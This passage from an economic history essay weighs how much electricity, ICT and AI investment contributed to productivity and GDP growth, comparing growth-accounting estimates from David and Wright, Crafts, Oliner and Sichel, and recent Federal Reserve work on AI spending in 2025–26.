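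A factory could gain from electricity without altering any of this, by buying current from a power station instead of running its own engine. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, explain that a factory with its own engine needs enough capacity for its busiest hour, while a power station needs less capacity per customer because its customers have different busy hours. If any gain can be attributed to electricity, this one can, though its timing depended partly on politics. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, electricity rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17. By then utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments, and holding companies were raising money for large stations and regional networks.

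Most factories that installed motors before the 1920s used "group drive", in which each motor turned a section of shafting that powered several related machines. Firms could add these motors to their existing plant, and it would not have been profitable to scrap buildings and shafts that still worked. David and Wright consider this the main cause of the slow adoption before the 1920s.

"Unit drive" put a separate motor on each machine. It eliminated heavy shafts and belts, so factories could be lighter and have a single floor. A worker could repair one machine while the others kept running, and each motor drew only the power its machine needed. These savings also seem attributable to electricity, because nobody could have afforded a small steam engine for every drill and lathe.

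The largest change was in factory layout. Once wires had replaced shafts, managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them. Surveys that Harry Jerome published in 1934 found widespread savings on moving materials in rearranged factories, largely because parts no longer travelled back and forth across the building. This gain is harder to attribute. Putting a motor on each machine doesn't improve the flow of work until somebody finds a better sequence, which is knowledge about production rather than electricity. But managers had limited use for such knowledge while machines had to stand where the shaft could drive them.

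It is even harder to decide whether mass production belongs with electricity. Henry Ford's moving assembly line came into full use at Highland Park just before the First World War. The plant used both group drive and unit drive, so the line did not depend on a motor on every machine. The line also relied on interchangeable parts, and it spread quickly in the 1920s partly because Ford was open about how it worked. Conveyors and other materials-handling machinery did not need electricity, although cheap current made it easier to recharge battery-powered trucks. Continuous chemical processes depended on electricity more, because many used electrical controls and large amounts of purchased power for heat.

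David and Wright say that each of these three developments might count as a kind of general-purpose technology, but they treat them as "tributary" to the dynamo, for brevity and thematic unity and because they consider electric power the more pervasive influence. Brevity and unity are fair reasons to arrange an essay this way, but they aren't evidence of how much productivity would have risen if factories had adopted the assembly line and kept their shafts.

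### The surge of the 1920s

TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before 1919, and by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that decade, the share of manufacturing power that came from electricity rose from just over 50 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

David and Wright asked whether this surge had a common cause. They borrowed the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth like yeast, which raises all industries together, and growth like mushrooms, which springs up here and there for unrelated reasons. Growth in the 1920s looked like yeast, with productivity growth accelerating in 13 of 14 major manufacturing groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. Capital per unit of output had risen in all 17 groups with available figures in 1899–1909 and in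 12 of them in 1909–19, but it fell in 15 in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital also rose most where firms had electrified most, as one would expect if unit drive was saving on buildings and equipment.

David and Wright attribute only part of the surge to electricity. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this flow, and laws of 1921 and 1924 ended it. After 1920, real hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and tried to keep their workers longer. This change had causes other than electricity, but it suited the new factories, where a careless or inexperienced worker could disrupt a fast-moving line.

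British factories also electrified between the wars, so they offer a partial check on the American case. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year in 1873–1913 to 1.9 per cent in 1924–37, and capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Electrification seems to have saved capital in both countries, but British TFP growth stayed far below the American rate of the 1920s.

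David and Wright point out that American employers could hire from a growing number of high-school graduates, who were used to learning routines and following instructions. In Britain, apprenticeship was in decline and no new form of technical schooling had replaced it. But Britain had also lost export markets in the 1920s and had an overvalued currency, so we can't attribute the whole difference to schools and wages.

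### What the growth accounts count as electrical

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) studied American electricity with the method he later used for British steam and added an estimate of spillovers. The table gives contributions to annual growth in percentage points.

| Source of growth | 1899–1929 | 1919–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of electric utilities | 0.21 | 0.18 |
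| TFP of electric utilities | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| TFP of electrical machinery makers | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Electrical equipment used by other firms | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Spillovers in manufacturing | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.98 |

With spillovers included, the total equals 28 per cent of the growth of output per person in 1899–1929 and 47 per cent in 1919–29. Without them, electricity contributed 0.36 percentage points a year over the whole period and 0.28 points in the 1920s, or about 13 per cent of that decade's growth in output per person. Crafts's estimate of electricity's contribution is higher for the 1920s than for the whole period only because it includes spillovers.

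The estimate rests on a regression in a companion paper by David and Wright, *Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics*. They compared manufacturing industries to see whether TFP growth accelerated more in those that adopted unit drive more widely. The result implied that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s. Manufacturing made up about 30 per cent of the economy, so Crafts multiplied 2.4 by 0.3 to get about 0.7 points for the whole economy. He assumed no spillovers before 1919 and none outside manufacturing.

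This kind of comparison can't separate the effect of the motor from the effects of whatever arrived with it. If the industries that put motors on their machines were also the ones that adopted assembly lines, the regression attributes the gains from both to unit drive. The 0.7 points would then measure the combined effect, and someone who regards mass production as a separate technology should credit electricity with less. The regression also leaves about half of the surge unexplained. Manufacturing TFP growth rose by 4.8 points, from 0.5 per cent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 per cent in 1919–29, and unit drive accounts for 2.4 of them.

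Other choices in the accounts matter less. No estimates exist of the income that electrical capital earned, so Crafts instead used its share of the total capital stock in 1925, the earliest year with data. Electrical equipment was much scarcer in 1899 than in 1925, so this exaggerates its contribution over the longer period. The accounts may also miss gains from reorganising offices. Crafts notes that researchers had not yet looked seriously for these gains, which might resemble those in factories.

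The spillover estimate also affects the comparison with steam. Leaving spillovers out, Crafts puts steam's contribution in Britain at 0.41 points a year in 1850–70, including railways and steamships. On the same basis, American electricity contributed 0.36 points a year in 1899–1929, and that figure is probably too high. Electricity looks clearly larger than steam only if the analyst counts the gains from reorganising factories around electricity but omits any similar gains from steam.

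### The turbine, the dynamo and the last year of electrification

Electric utilities are the largest item in the accounts apart from spillovers, and a power station contains much that is not electrical. Something has to turn the dynamo for it to produce current, and in large stations this was often a steam turbine, in which steam pushes against blades and spins a shaft. Alexander Field, an American economic historian who doubts that general-purpose technologies are a useful category, objected in 2011 to starting the story with the dynamo, because engineers had been working on dynamos for decades. He argued that the critical step towards commercial electric power was the steam turbine.

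Bekar and colleagues concede that their earlier book placed too much emphasis on the practical dynamo of 1867. But they count technologies as bodies of knowledge, so they reply that electricity is all the knowledge of how to generate and distribute current. That includes the dynamo, alternator, transformer, rotary converter and transmission line, and they consider none of these the critical invention.

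This answers the complaint about the dynamo but leaves open where the turbine belongs. In a footnote, Bekar and colleagues place the steam turbine outside electricity and call it a complementary technology. Excluding the turbine from knowledge of how to generate current is odd, because many stations could not have generated current without it. One could defend the exclusion by saying that turbines also drove ships, but transformers and motors have uses outside power stations too. The choice affects Crafts's accounts, because if turbines and boilers belong with steam, so does part of the 0.21 points from utility capital.

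Economists also disagree about when electrification ended. Jovanovic and Rousseau's definition of a general-purpose technology requires a lasting effect on the whole economy. They dated the electrical era from 1894 to 1930 so they could compare it with the information technology era, which they began in 1971. Bekar and colleagues call the dates arbitrary. They argue that many inventions since 1930 could not have existed without electricity, and they see no end to its role as a general-purpose technology in the foreseeable future.

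Each position suits a different purpose. Someone studying how long an economy takes to adopt a new source of power needs the period when factories were switching, and most had switched by 1930. But those dates would be a poor choice for measuring everything electricity made possible, because they leave out television and the computer. A longer period would include these inventions, but if every invention that needs electric power counts towards electricity's contribution, then almost all growth since the 1920s has been electrical, and computing can't be a separate technology. Most writers avoid this by crediting electricity with enabling the computer while counting the computer's contribution separately, as Crafts does.

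### Gordon's clusters and the spread of growth over industries

The American economist Robert Gordon drew a wider boundary. He attributes the fast productivity growth of the mid-twentieth century to "great inventions" that fall into four clusters:

- electricity
- the internal combustion engine, with inventions that followed from it, such as interstate highways and supermarkets
- "rearranging molecules", meaning chemicals and pharmaceuticals
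- entertainment, communication and information

Gordon estimates that TFP grew by 1.89 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, against 0.46 per cent in 1890–1920 and 0.64 per cent in 1970–2014. He attributes the faster growth to the whole group of technologies rather than to electricity alone, but he did not calculate how much each cluster contributed. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) calculated the contribution of the group as a whole in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, using new estimates for 38 sectors of the American economy between 1899 and 1941.

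Bakker and colleagues first revised the estimate of total factor productivity (TFP) growth. The standard estimate, by the economist John Kendrick, was 1.7 per cent a year over these decades. Kendrick allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations but not for the rise in schooling within each occupation. Bakker and colleagues included the rise in schooling and found TFP growth of 1.3 per cent a year, which left less growth to attribute to any invention.

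They then measured each sector's contribution by multiplying its TFP growth by its share of value added. The sectors in Gordon's four clusters contributed 0.49 points a year, or about 38 per cent of TFP growth. Nearly half of that came from wholesale and retail trade. Gordon includes trade because supermarkets depended on cars and lorries, but trade also gained from other changes, such as larger stores. Without it, the clusters' share of TFP growth falls to 21 per cent. That is still more than twice their remaining sectors' 9 per cent share of value added, so the great inventions mattered whether or not trade is included.

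The three sectors that contributed most to productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 were wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming. Productivity grew faster in entertainment, electric utilities and transport equipment, but these sectors were small. Trade ranked only 24th in TFP growth but contributed the most because it made up about 14 per cent of value added. The leading industries also changed over the period, and a sector's rank in one decade was a poor predictor of its rank in the next.

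Bakker and colleagues therefore reject the claims that a few great inventions produced most of the growth and that electricity drove growth indirectly through spillovers. Using a method similar to David's, they related changes in TFP growth to the growth of electric motors or other equipment from the great inventions, and they advise caution about the results. Even with spillovers included, the great inventions could account for 55 per cent of TFP growth in 1929–41, their strongest period. That share is large, and its timing fits poorly with an electrical era that ends in 1930, although the figure covers all four clusters of great inventions.

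David and Wright agree with Bakker and colleagues that growth was widespread, but the two groups draw opposite conclusions from it. David and Wright take gains in 13 of 14 manufacturing groups as a sign that one force was acting on all of them. Bakker and colleagues see gains across the whole economy as a sign that American conditions favoured many kinds of improvement. They point to an educated workforce, close links between universities and business, and competition that allowed new firms to displace old ones. They also cite research showing that American firms used new technology much more efficiently than German firms, which were protected by cartels.

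Part of the disagreement comes from differences in coverage. David and Wright studied manufacturing in the 1920s, when it produced about three quarters of all TFP growth, while Bakker and colleagues covered four decades in which manufacturing's average share was about 40 per cent. Electricity is more plausible as a common cause of growth in the first case than in the second. Productivity growth across many industries can't settle the question alone, because electrification and a competitive economy would both have produced it. Evidence that the industries that electrified most also gained most is more useful, and it comes mainly from manufacturing.

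### Tests with patents and productivity trends

Two pairs of researchers have asked whether electricity was a general-purpose technology at all. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents, on the reasoning that a general-purpose technology should lead to later inventions in many industries. An inventor's patent cites earlier patents that the invention builds on, so citations give a rough record of influence. They scored each patent's generality with an index of this form:

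generality = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of its later citations that come from each industry)

A patent that only one industry cites scores 0, and a patent that four industries cite equally scores 0.75.

Using citations from 1976 to 2002, Moser and Nicholas found that electrical patents were unusually original, rarely citing earlier ones. But they were less general than patents in some other fields, especially chemicals, and they received fewer citations over a shorter period. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

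Bekar and colleagues reply that patents are a poor record of what electricity made possible. An inventor patenting a washing machine need not cite the invention of electric power, and inventors cite a technology less as it becomes commonplace. Much of the redesign of the factory floor was never patented. The data on originality also left out computers and communications, two of electricity's main uses. It can also be unclear which technology a patent belongs to. One of the most general patents in Moser and Nicholas's study was for an electrical contact using a silver-copper alloy. Moser and Nicholas stressed the chemical discovery behind it, while Bekar and colleagues count it as part of electricity.

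These objections are convincing as far as patents go. The study shows that the electrical patents in its sample did not have unusually wide influence on later patents, which is narrower than what its authors claimed. But Bekar and colleagues also argue that such data could never refute the claim that electricity is a general-purpose technology, since evidence may always turn up later. They do accept that the claim becomes doubtful if researchers look for their six characteristics and fail to find them. This standard is more useful, though someone still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

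In a 2002 paper, Ristuccia and Solomou looked at productivity instead. They assumed that electrification should produce a marked rise in labour productivity, concentrated in manufacturing and spread evenly across its industries. They collected figures for the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, and used a statistical filter to separate the trend in the long American series from booms and slumps.

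| Country | Earlier growth of manufacturing labour productivity (% a year) | Later growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.3 (1889–1906) | 2.2 (1906–29) |
| Britain | 1.3 (1870–1913) | 2.5 (1929–37) |
| Japan | 0.9 (1896–1927) | 3.1 (1927–38) |
| Germany | 2.1 (1885–1913) | 2.8 (1925–38) |

Growth accelerated in the first three countries, and the accelerations correlated with the spread of electricity. Germany's later growth rate was no better than in earlier good periods, such as 1902–13, and did not make up for the losses of the war and its aftermath. American trend growth accelerated between 1906 and 1924 and then stayed at the higher rate. Ristuccia and Solomou attribute part of the very fast growth of the 1920s to the business cycle.

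If they are right about the cycle, the surge that David and Wright set out to explain is smaller than it looks, and Crafts's spillover estimate may be too large. The trend also began to rise when electricity still drove a minority of factory machines, which is awkward for an explanation based on electricity. But this kind of filter can blur the date of a sudden change, so the early start is weaker evidence than the rise itself.

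By 2014 Ristuccia and Solomou had become more critical of the theory of general-purpose technologies. They thought every version of it predicted at least an eventual surge in productivity, but they found only modest gains from electricity. They argued that this challenged the usefulness of the whole theory, which either described technologies that do not exist or restated the familiar point that big inventions matter for growth.

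Bekar and colleagues say this misreads the theory. Early models did predict a slowdown and then a surge after each new general-purpose technology, but they were built to produce that pattern. In later models, including one by Carlaw and Lipsey, several such technologies overlap, and the rise of one can hide the decline of another. A new technology may therefore keep growth from fading without speeding it up. Bekar and colleagues add that electricity was probably powerful enough to have a visible effect by itself.

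The reply weakens Ristuccia and Solomou's broader conclusion, because a small surge does not refute a theory that does not predict one. It also weakens the common argument that the surge of the 1920s shows electricity was a general-purpose technology. If such a technology can spread and be superseded without a surge, then the surge can't show this, and the case for electricity has to rest on what happened inside the factories.

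## Computers, software and telecommunications counted as one technology

For computing, Crafts used figures by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, whose method he had applied to steam and electricity. They group computer hardware, software and telecommunications equipment as information and communications technology (ICT). Defined this way, ICT contributed more to yearly productivity growth than steam ever did, but much of its early lead depends on the grouping. American statisticians now record spending on AI under the same headings, so the grouping also limits what economists can find out about AI.

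### The seven parts of the total

Oliner and Sichel (2002), in *Information Technology and Productivity*, divide American business outside farming into five industries. Three make hardware, software and telecommunications equipment, a fourth makes semiconductors, and the fifth makes everything else. They calculate ICT's contribution to labor productivity growth by adding the contributions from capital deepening in the first three kinds of capital and from TFP growth in the four industries that supply them.

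Capital deepening needs an income share for each kind of equipment. Firms don't report what their computers earn, so the share has to come from a formula, shown here without its tax adjustment:

income share = (net return + depreciation − expected price gain) × value of the stock ÷ total income

Suppose investors want a net return of 5 per cent, a computer loses 30 per cent of its value each year as it ages, and the price of computers falls by a further 20 per cent a year. A $1,000 computer must then earn $550 a year to be worth buying. An office building that loses 3 per cent a year and keeps its price needs to earn only $80 a year for each $1,000 invested. Computers therefore have a much larger weight in the accounts than their share of the capital stock.

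Oliner and Sichel infer own TFP growth from prices, as Crafts did for steam power. This method gives the wrong answer if prices fall only because profit margins shrink, but margins explain little of the fall in prices at Intel, the largest maker of processors. Intel's prices fell by an average of 24.5 per cent a quarter between 1993 and 1999, and by 21 per cent after adjusting for margins.

The table gives the results in percentage points a year. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

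| Contribution to labour productivity growth | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening: hardware | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Capital deepening: software | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Capital deepening: telecommunications | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| *All ICT capital deepening* | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Own TFP: semiconductors | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Own TFP: hardware | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
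| Own TFP: software | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Own TFP: telecommunications | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| *All ICT own TFP* | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| **Total ICT** | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

ICT accounts for half of labour productivity growth in the first period and almost three quarters in the last.

### Taking out software or telecommunications

Because the table lists each part separately, a reader can redraw the boundary by leaving rows out:

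| What counts as the technology | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ICT | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Without telecommunications | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.61 |
| Without software | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| Hardware and semiconductors only | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.15 |

Software matters most for the early 1990s. ICT's contribution rose by 0.19 points between the first two periods with software included, but hardly changed without it. How broadly ICT is defined also affects the best-known result in this literature, that ICT explains the revival of American productivity after 1995. Labour productivity growth rose by 0.89 points between the second and third periods, and ICT's contribution rose by 0.92 points, more than the whole increase. The contribution of hardware and semiconductors alone rose by 0.70 points, so a narrow definition still explains about four fifths of the increase.

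Most early studies counted hardware alone, as Crafts points out. National statistics encouraged this, because the United States did not treat software as investment until 1999, according to *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Until then, a company's spending on software counted as a running cost, like stationery, and not as capital. Oliner and Sichel at first made their own estimate of the software stock. After they switched to official figures, with other revisions and one more year of data, software capital's contribution to the late-1990s acceleration rose from 0.04 points to 0.13.

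The case for grouping software with hardware is stronger than the case for grouping railways with steam engines. A steam engine could drive a mill or a pump without railways, but a computer does nothing without software, and software needs a computer to run on. The case for including telecommunications equipment is weaker, because telephone networks are older than computers and much of the equipment in use in the 1970s owed little to them. Telephone equipment came to contain more chips over time, so the grouping fits 2001 better than 1974.

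Chips cross all these boundaries because they also go into cars and exports. In his 2001 paper, Crafts counted only 60 per cent of the semiconductor industry's productivity gains as ICT, while Oliner and Sichel counted all of them in 2002. Using Crafts's proportion would lower the total for 1996–2001 by about 0.17 points.

### Why steam contributed less

Crafts estimates that stationary steam engines and railways together added at most 0.38 percentage points a year to growth, with the peak in 1850–70. Including steamships, as he did in 2004, raises this to 0.41, still well below ICT's 0.68 in 1974–90.

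ICT contributed more to growth than steam because its capital stock and its suppliers' productivity grew faster, not because it was larger. Stationary engines and railways together earned 3.3 per cent of British national income in 1850–70, the same share that ICT capital earned in the United States in 1974–90. But horsepower per worker and railway capital per worker grew by between 5 and 6 per cent a year, while the ICT figures imply growth of about 12 per cent. Capital deepening therefore contributed 0.18 percentage points for steam and 0.41 for ICT. The difference in suppliers' productivity was even greater. Railways had 4 per cent of output and TFP growth of 3.5 per cent a year. The industries making ICT had only 1.4 per cent of output, but their contribution of 0.27 points implies TFP growth of about 19 per cent a year. Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's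 Law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a chip.

ICT's lead over steam also depends on defining both broadly or both narrowly. Hardware and semiconductors alone contributed 0.42 points in 1974–90, level with steam under its broadest definition. A narrow definition of steam is the fairer match for them, and stationary engines never contributed more than 0.14 points.

The estimate also depends on how the economy is defined. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh included software and telecommunications, but they also counted as income the services that households get from their own cars and appliances, which made ICT a smaller share of a larger total. They estimated that ICT capital contributed 0.32 percentage points a year for 1973–90, compared with Oliner and Sichel's 0.41 for almost the same years.

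### Quality-adjusted prices

Part of the difference between ICT and steam comes from better price statistics. Suppose a computer costs $2,000 this year, and next year's model costs the same but does twice as much work. A price index that ignores the improvement shows no change, so next year's buyer seems to have bought the same amount of capital. A quality-adjusted index shows that the price has halved and the buyer has bought twice as much. Statisticians adjust for quality by estimating how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory. Economists call the results hedonic prices, and the American national accounts have used them for computers since 1985.

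These prices raise ICT's measured contribution in two ways. The measured stock of computers grows faster, which increases capital deepening, and measured computer prices fall faster, which Oliner and Sichel's method treats as higher TFP growth among computer makers. Nobody has built similar indices for steam engines or electric motors. Counting steam engines by horsepower accounts for greater power but misses improvements such as steadier motion.

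To estimate the effect of quality adjustment, Crafts compared the United States with Britain, which still used traditional price methods for computers. Computer prices fell faster in the American statistics than in the British ones, by 7.3 percentage points a year in 1979–89 and 8.8 points in 1989–94. For software the differences were 0.6 and 3.4 points. He concluded that quality adjustment added a little less than 0.1 points a year to capital deepening and about as much to own TFP growth. Without it, ICT's contribution would fall from 0.68 points to about 0.5. In his 2001 paper he judged that this would leave ICT before 1995 well ahead of steam but only about level with American electricity in 1899–1929.

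The adjustment would lower the estimate more under a narrow definition of computing. In the 1980s nearly all of it applied to hardware, so the 0.42 points for hardware and semiconductors would drop to roughly 0.25, well below the figure for steam under its widest definition.

The adjustment does not inflate the figures, because a faster computer really is more capital. But economists have made this correction for ICT and not for other technologies, and even for ICT it is incomplete. Oliner and Sichel thought the price of software was very uncertain, since programmers in the 1990s still wrote much of it line by line while firms increasingly bought ready-made packages. They also cited evidence that telecommunications prices had fallen faster than official statistics recorded. If so, both contributions in their table are too low.

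### Solow's productivity paradox

Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His remark became known as the productivity paradox. Brynjolfsson (1993) noted in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* that computing power in the American economy had increased more than a hundredfold since 1970 with little visible effect on productivity, especially in services. But Oliner and Sichel (1994) reported in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* that many academics and journalists had come to believe that businesses had at last learned to use their computers well.

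David had answered Solow by pointing to how long electricity took to raise productivity. Crafts argued instead that ICT was already having an effect. It contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in 1974–90, more than steam at its peak, although ICT capital earned only about 3 per cent of income. In his view, the real puzzle was why economists had expected too much too soon.

This is convincing about the size of ICT's contribution, but it does not explain why overall productivity grew so slowly in those years. If ICT supplied half of the 1.36 per cent, all other sources together supplied only 0.68 points. People looking for the computer's effect were noticing that weakness.

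Crafts also acknowledges that his figures are gross, meaning they make no allowance for other investment that ICT replaced. The contribution of non-ICT capital fell from 0.37 points a year in 1974–90 to 0.06 in 1991–95. Firms may have bought computers instead of some other machines, in which case the net gain from ICT was smaller than the table suggests.

Solow's remark holds up best on spillovers, the gains other industries receive without paying for them. Crafts found no reliable sign of them before 1995, and Stiroh's detailed study of 1974–91 could not show that investment in computers raised an industry's TFP growth. In the late 1990s TFP growth did accelerate outside the industries making computers, but estimates of how much varied widely. Among four studies of the overall acceleration compared by the Chicago Fed (2003), the President's Council of Economic Advisers attributed 0.13 of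 1.21 points to ICT production, while Oliner and Sichel attributed 0.36 of 0.41. The rest might include spillovers from using ICT, or it might reflect a boom. Oliner and Sichel's estimate for industries other than computers and chips fell from 0.31 points to 0.06 after they revised the data and added 2000 and the recession year 2001. They thought the business cycle was the likely reason for the fall.

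### Where AI appears in national accounts

National accounts classify spending by type of product, not by what the product is used for. They put a server that runs a language model in the same category as one that runs payrolls. They count the building that houses it as a structure and the program as software, and they may count part of the cost of developing a model as research. Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and productivity*, accordingly treat AI as a combination of software, hardware and databases, and note that official statistics measure only some of these. Anyone who repeated Oliner and Sichel's calculation today would therefore count AI's contribution as part of ICT's by default.

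Cloud computing makes the tracing harder. When a company buys a server, the server counts as part of its industry's capital. If the company rents the same computing power over the internet, statisticians usually record the rent as a running cost and the server as the cloud provider's capital. In a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes capital look more concentrated in the software industry than its use is. They also report that making and using software accounted for about half of American labour productivity growth. That figure covers every kind of software, so it is only a loose upper limit on what AI software contributed.

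### AI investment and GDP growth in 2025 and 2026

Most recent estimates of AI's part in American growth measure how much of the increase in GDP consisted of spending on AI equipment and buildings. Growth accounts, such as those for ICT, measure how much more workers produced because they had the equipment, so similar figures from the two methods can mean different things.

Imports show the difference. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, gave ColoradoBiz the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000. The sale adds mostly the $500 markup to GDP. Similarly, a $10 million shipment of Taiwanese servers raises investment by $10 million and reduces net exports by $10 million, leaving GDP unchanged. Growth accounts would still include these servers for as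 long as American firms used them. A data centre that builders in Texas have just finished adds to GDP even if it stands empty.

The most carefully explained estimate comes from three economists at the Federal Reserve Board. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, count investment in software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and related equipment. Each category's contribution is roughly:

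contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × growth in the quarter

A category that makes up 1 per cent of GDP and grows by 10 per cent in a quarter adds 0.01 × 4 × 10 = 0.4 percentage points to yearly GDP growth, where the 4 converts quarterly growth into a yearly rate. The calculation then adds net exports of computers and parts, which are negative. Some imported computers go to households rather than firms, so it scales down net exports in line with the share of capital goods in trade.

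Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI-related investment, after subtracting net imports, added about 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, a little over a third of the total. Without the 0.45-point subtraction for net imports, it would have added about 1.18 points, or more than half.

Soto and colleagues say that the categories are a matter of judgement. The power facilities category includes lines and substations for ordinary factories. The researchers leave out communications equipment, although data centres use a lot of it, because that category also contains mobile phone and broadcasting equipment. Company reports have a similar problem. Servers and networking made up only about a third of Amazon's plant and equipment at the end of 2025, and much of its spending goes on warehouses. One alternative is to extend the trend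 from before 2023 and count everything above it as AI, but Soto and colleagues warn that this becomes less reliable as other changes accumulate.

Estimates of how much technology investment contributed to American growth in 2025 range from almost none of it to almost all of it. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, cites a calculation by Jason Furman of Harvard that investment in technology and software made up 92 per cent of growth in the first half of the year. Knightley thinks some analysts define technology investment too broadly, and notes that others get far lower figures by subtracting imports. One of these is the analyst Joseph Politano, who attributes 0.2 percentage points of that year's 2.2 per cent growth to AI investment, according to Tom's Hardware. In the same article, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs puts the boost at "basically zero".

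The choice of categories can also change AI's measured size, even before analysts subtract imports. Data centre buildings are the item analysts can most directly attribute to AI, but they make up only 1 per cent of private business investment, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) adds research and development to hardware, software and data centres. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) also included spending by households whose technology shares had risen in value. By their count, AI accounted for about a third of growth in late 2025, but 0.3 percentage points came from this extra spending, which was an effect of share prices rather than the technology itself.

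I would put more trust in the estimates that subtract imports as answers to the question of what raised American GDP.

They are less useful for judging AI as a technology, because a chip made in Taiwan is as much a part of AI as one made in Arizona.

### Giving AI its own line

Quality adjustment may matter more for AI than it did for computers. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that American AI production was worth about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8 per cent of GDP, and that its quality-adjusted growth was roughly 2,600 per cent a year. In a companion paper, *Measuring the AI Economy*, they estimate that spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 per cent a year and computing capacity by more than 200 per cent. They attribute the largest part of the remaining growth to better algorithms, based partly on the falling price of using a model of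 a given performance.

Growth of 2,600 per cent is a 27-fold increase, or 3.3 in the logarithms that growth accountants use for large changes. If AI's share of GDP averaged 0.6 per cent over 2024 and 2025, its contribution to growth using such an index would be roughly 3.3 × 0.6, or 2 percentage points, nearly as much as all the growth recorded in 2025. The true figure would probably be lower, since some AI output is an input to other products and the share for 2024 is a guess. Bontadini and colleagues note that no official price index captures these price declines, so most of this growth, if it is real, is missing from GDP.

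In June 2025, the UN Economic and Social Council adopted a resolution on a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rules for compiling GDP. According to the IMF slides *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, the new rules make AI an "of which" item within computer software, meaning that countries report it as part of the software total. Data and databases get a separate category. If a firm buys AI software, statisticians value it at the market price. If the firm builds its own, they value it at cost, however much the software later earns.

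Filling in the new line will be difficult. In a consultation run by the UN Statistics Division, some respondents doubted that countries could supply separate figures for software, AI and data. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tries to avoid this problem for the European Union. It multiplies existing totals by an AI share estimated from patents, university courses and workforce statistics. Its total includes spending on skills, which national accounts do not normally treat as investment.

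The new line is also narrower in scope than the estimates for 2025 and 2026. It covers AI software, while servers are still counted under computer hardware and data centres under buildings. A historian who used it to compare AI with steam would leave out AI's physical equipment, whereas Crafts counted the steam engines themselves.

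## The list of 24 general-purpose technologies and its critics

Economic historians have tried to sort technologies by the knowledge behind a product, while national accountants sort them by the kind of product people buy. The historians' best-known result is the list of 24 general-purpose technologies in *Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005). It runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar argue that such technologies have largely driven long-term growth in the West since people began to farm.

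| Period | Entries |
|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to 1600 | waterwheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| Late 18th century | steam engine, factory system |
| 19th century | railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | motor vehicle, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production, Internet, biotechnology |
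| 21st century | nanotechnology |

Some later copies have 26 entries, because editors have added money and artificial intelligence.

The list's boundaries differ from those in the growth accounts. The steam engine, the railway and the iron steamship have separate entries, while Crafts added all three together. The computer and the Internet also have separate entries, whereas Oliner and Sichel add computers to telecommunications equipment. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) describes information and communications technology as a fusion of two general-purpose technologies, and suggests that one might define such a technology by what it absorbs over time.

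Three entries are ways of organising work: the factory system, mass production, and lean production, which Japanese carmakers developed to keep stocks and waste low. David and Wright treated mass production as subordinate to electricity, but Lipsey and colleagues list it separately.

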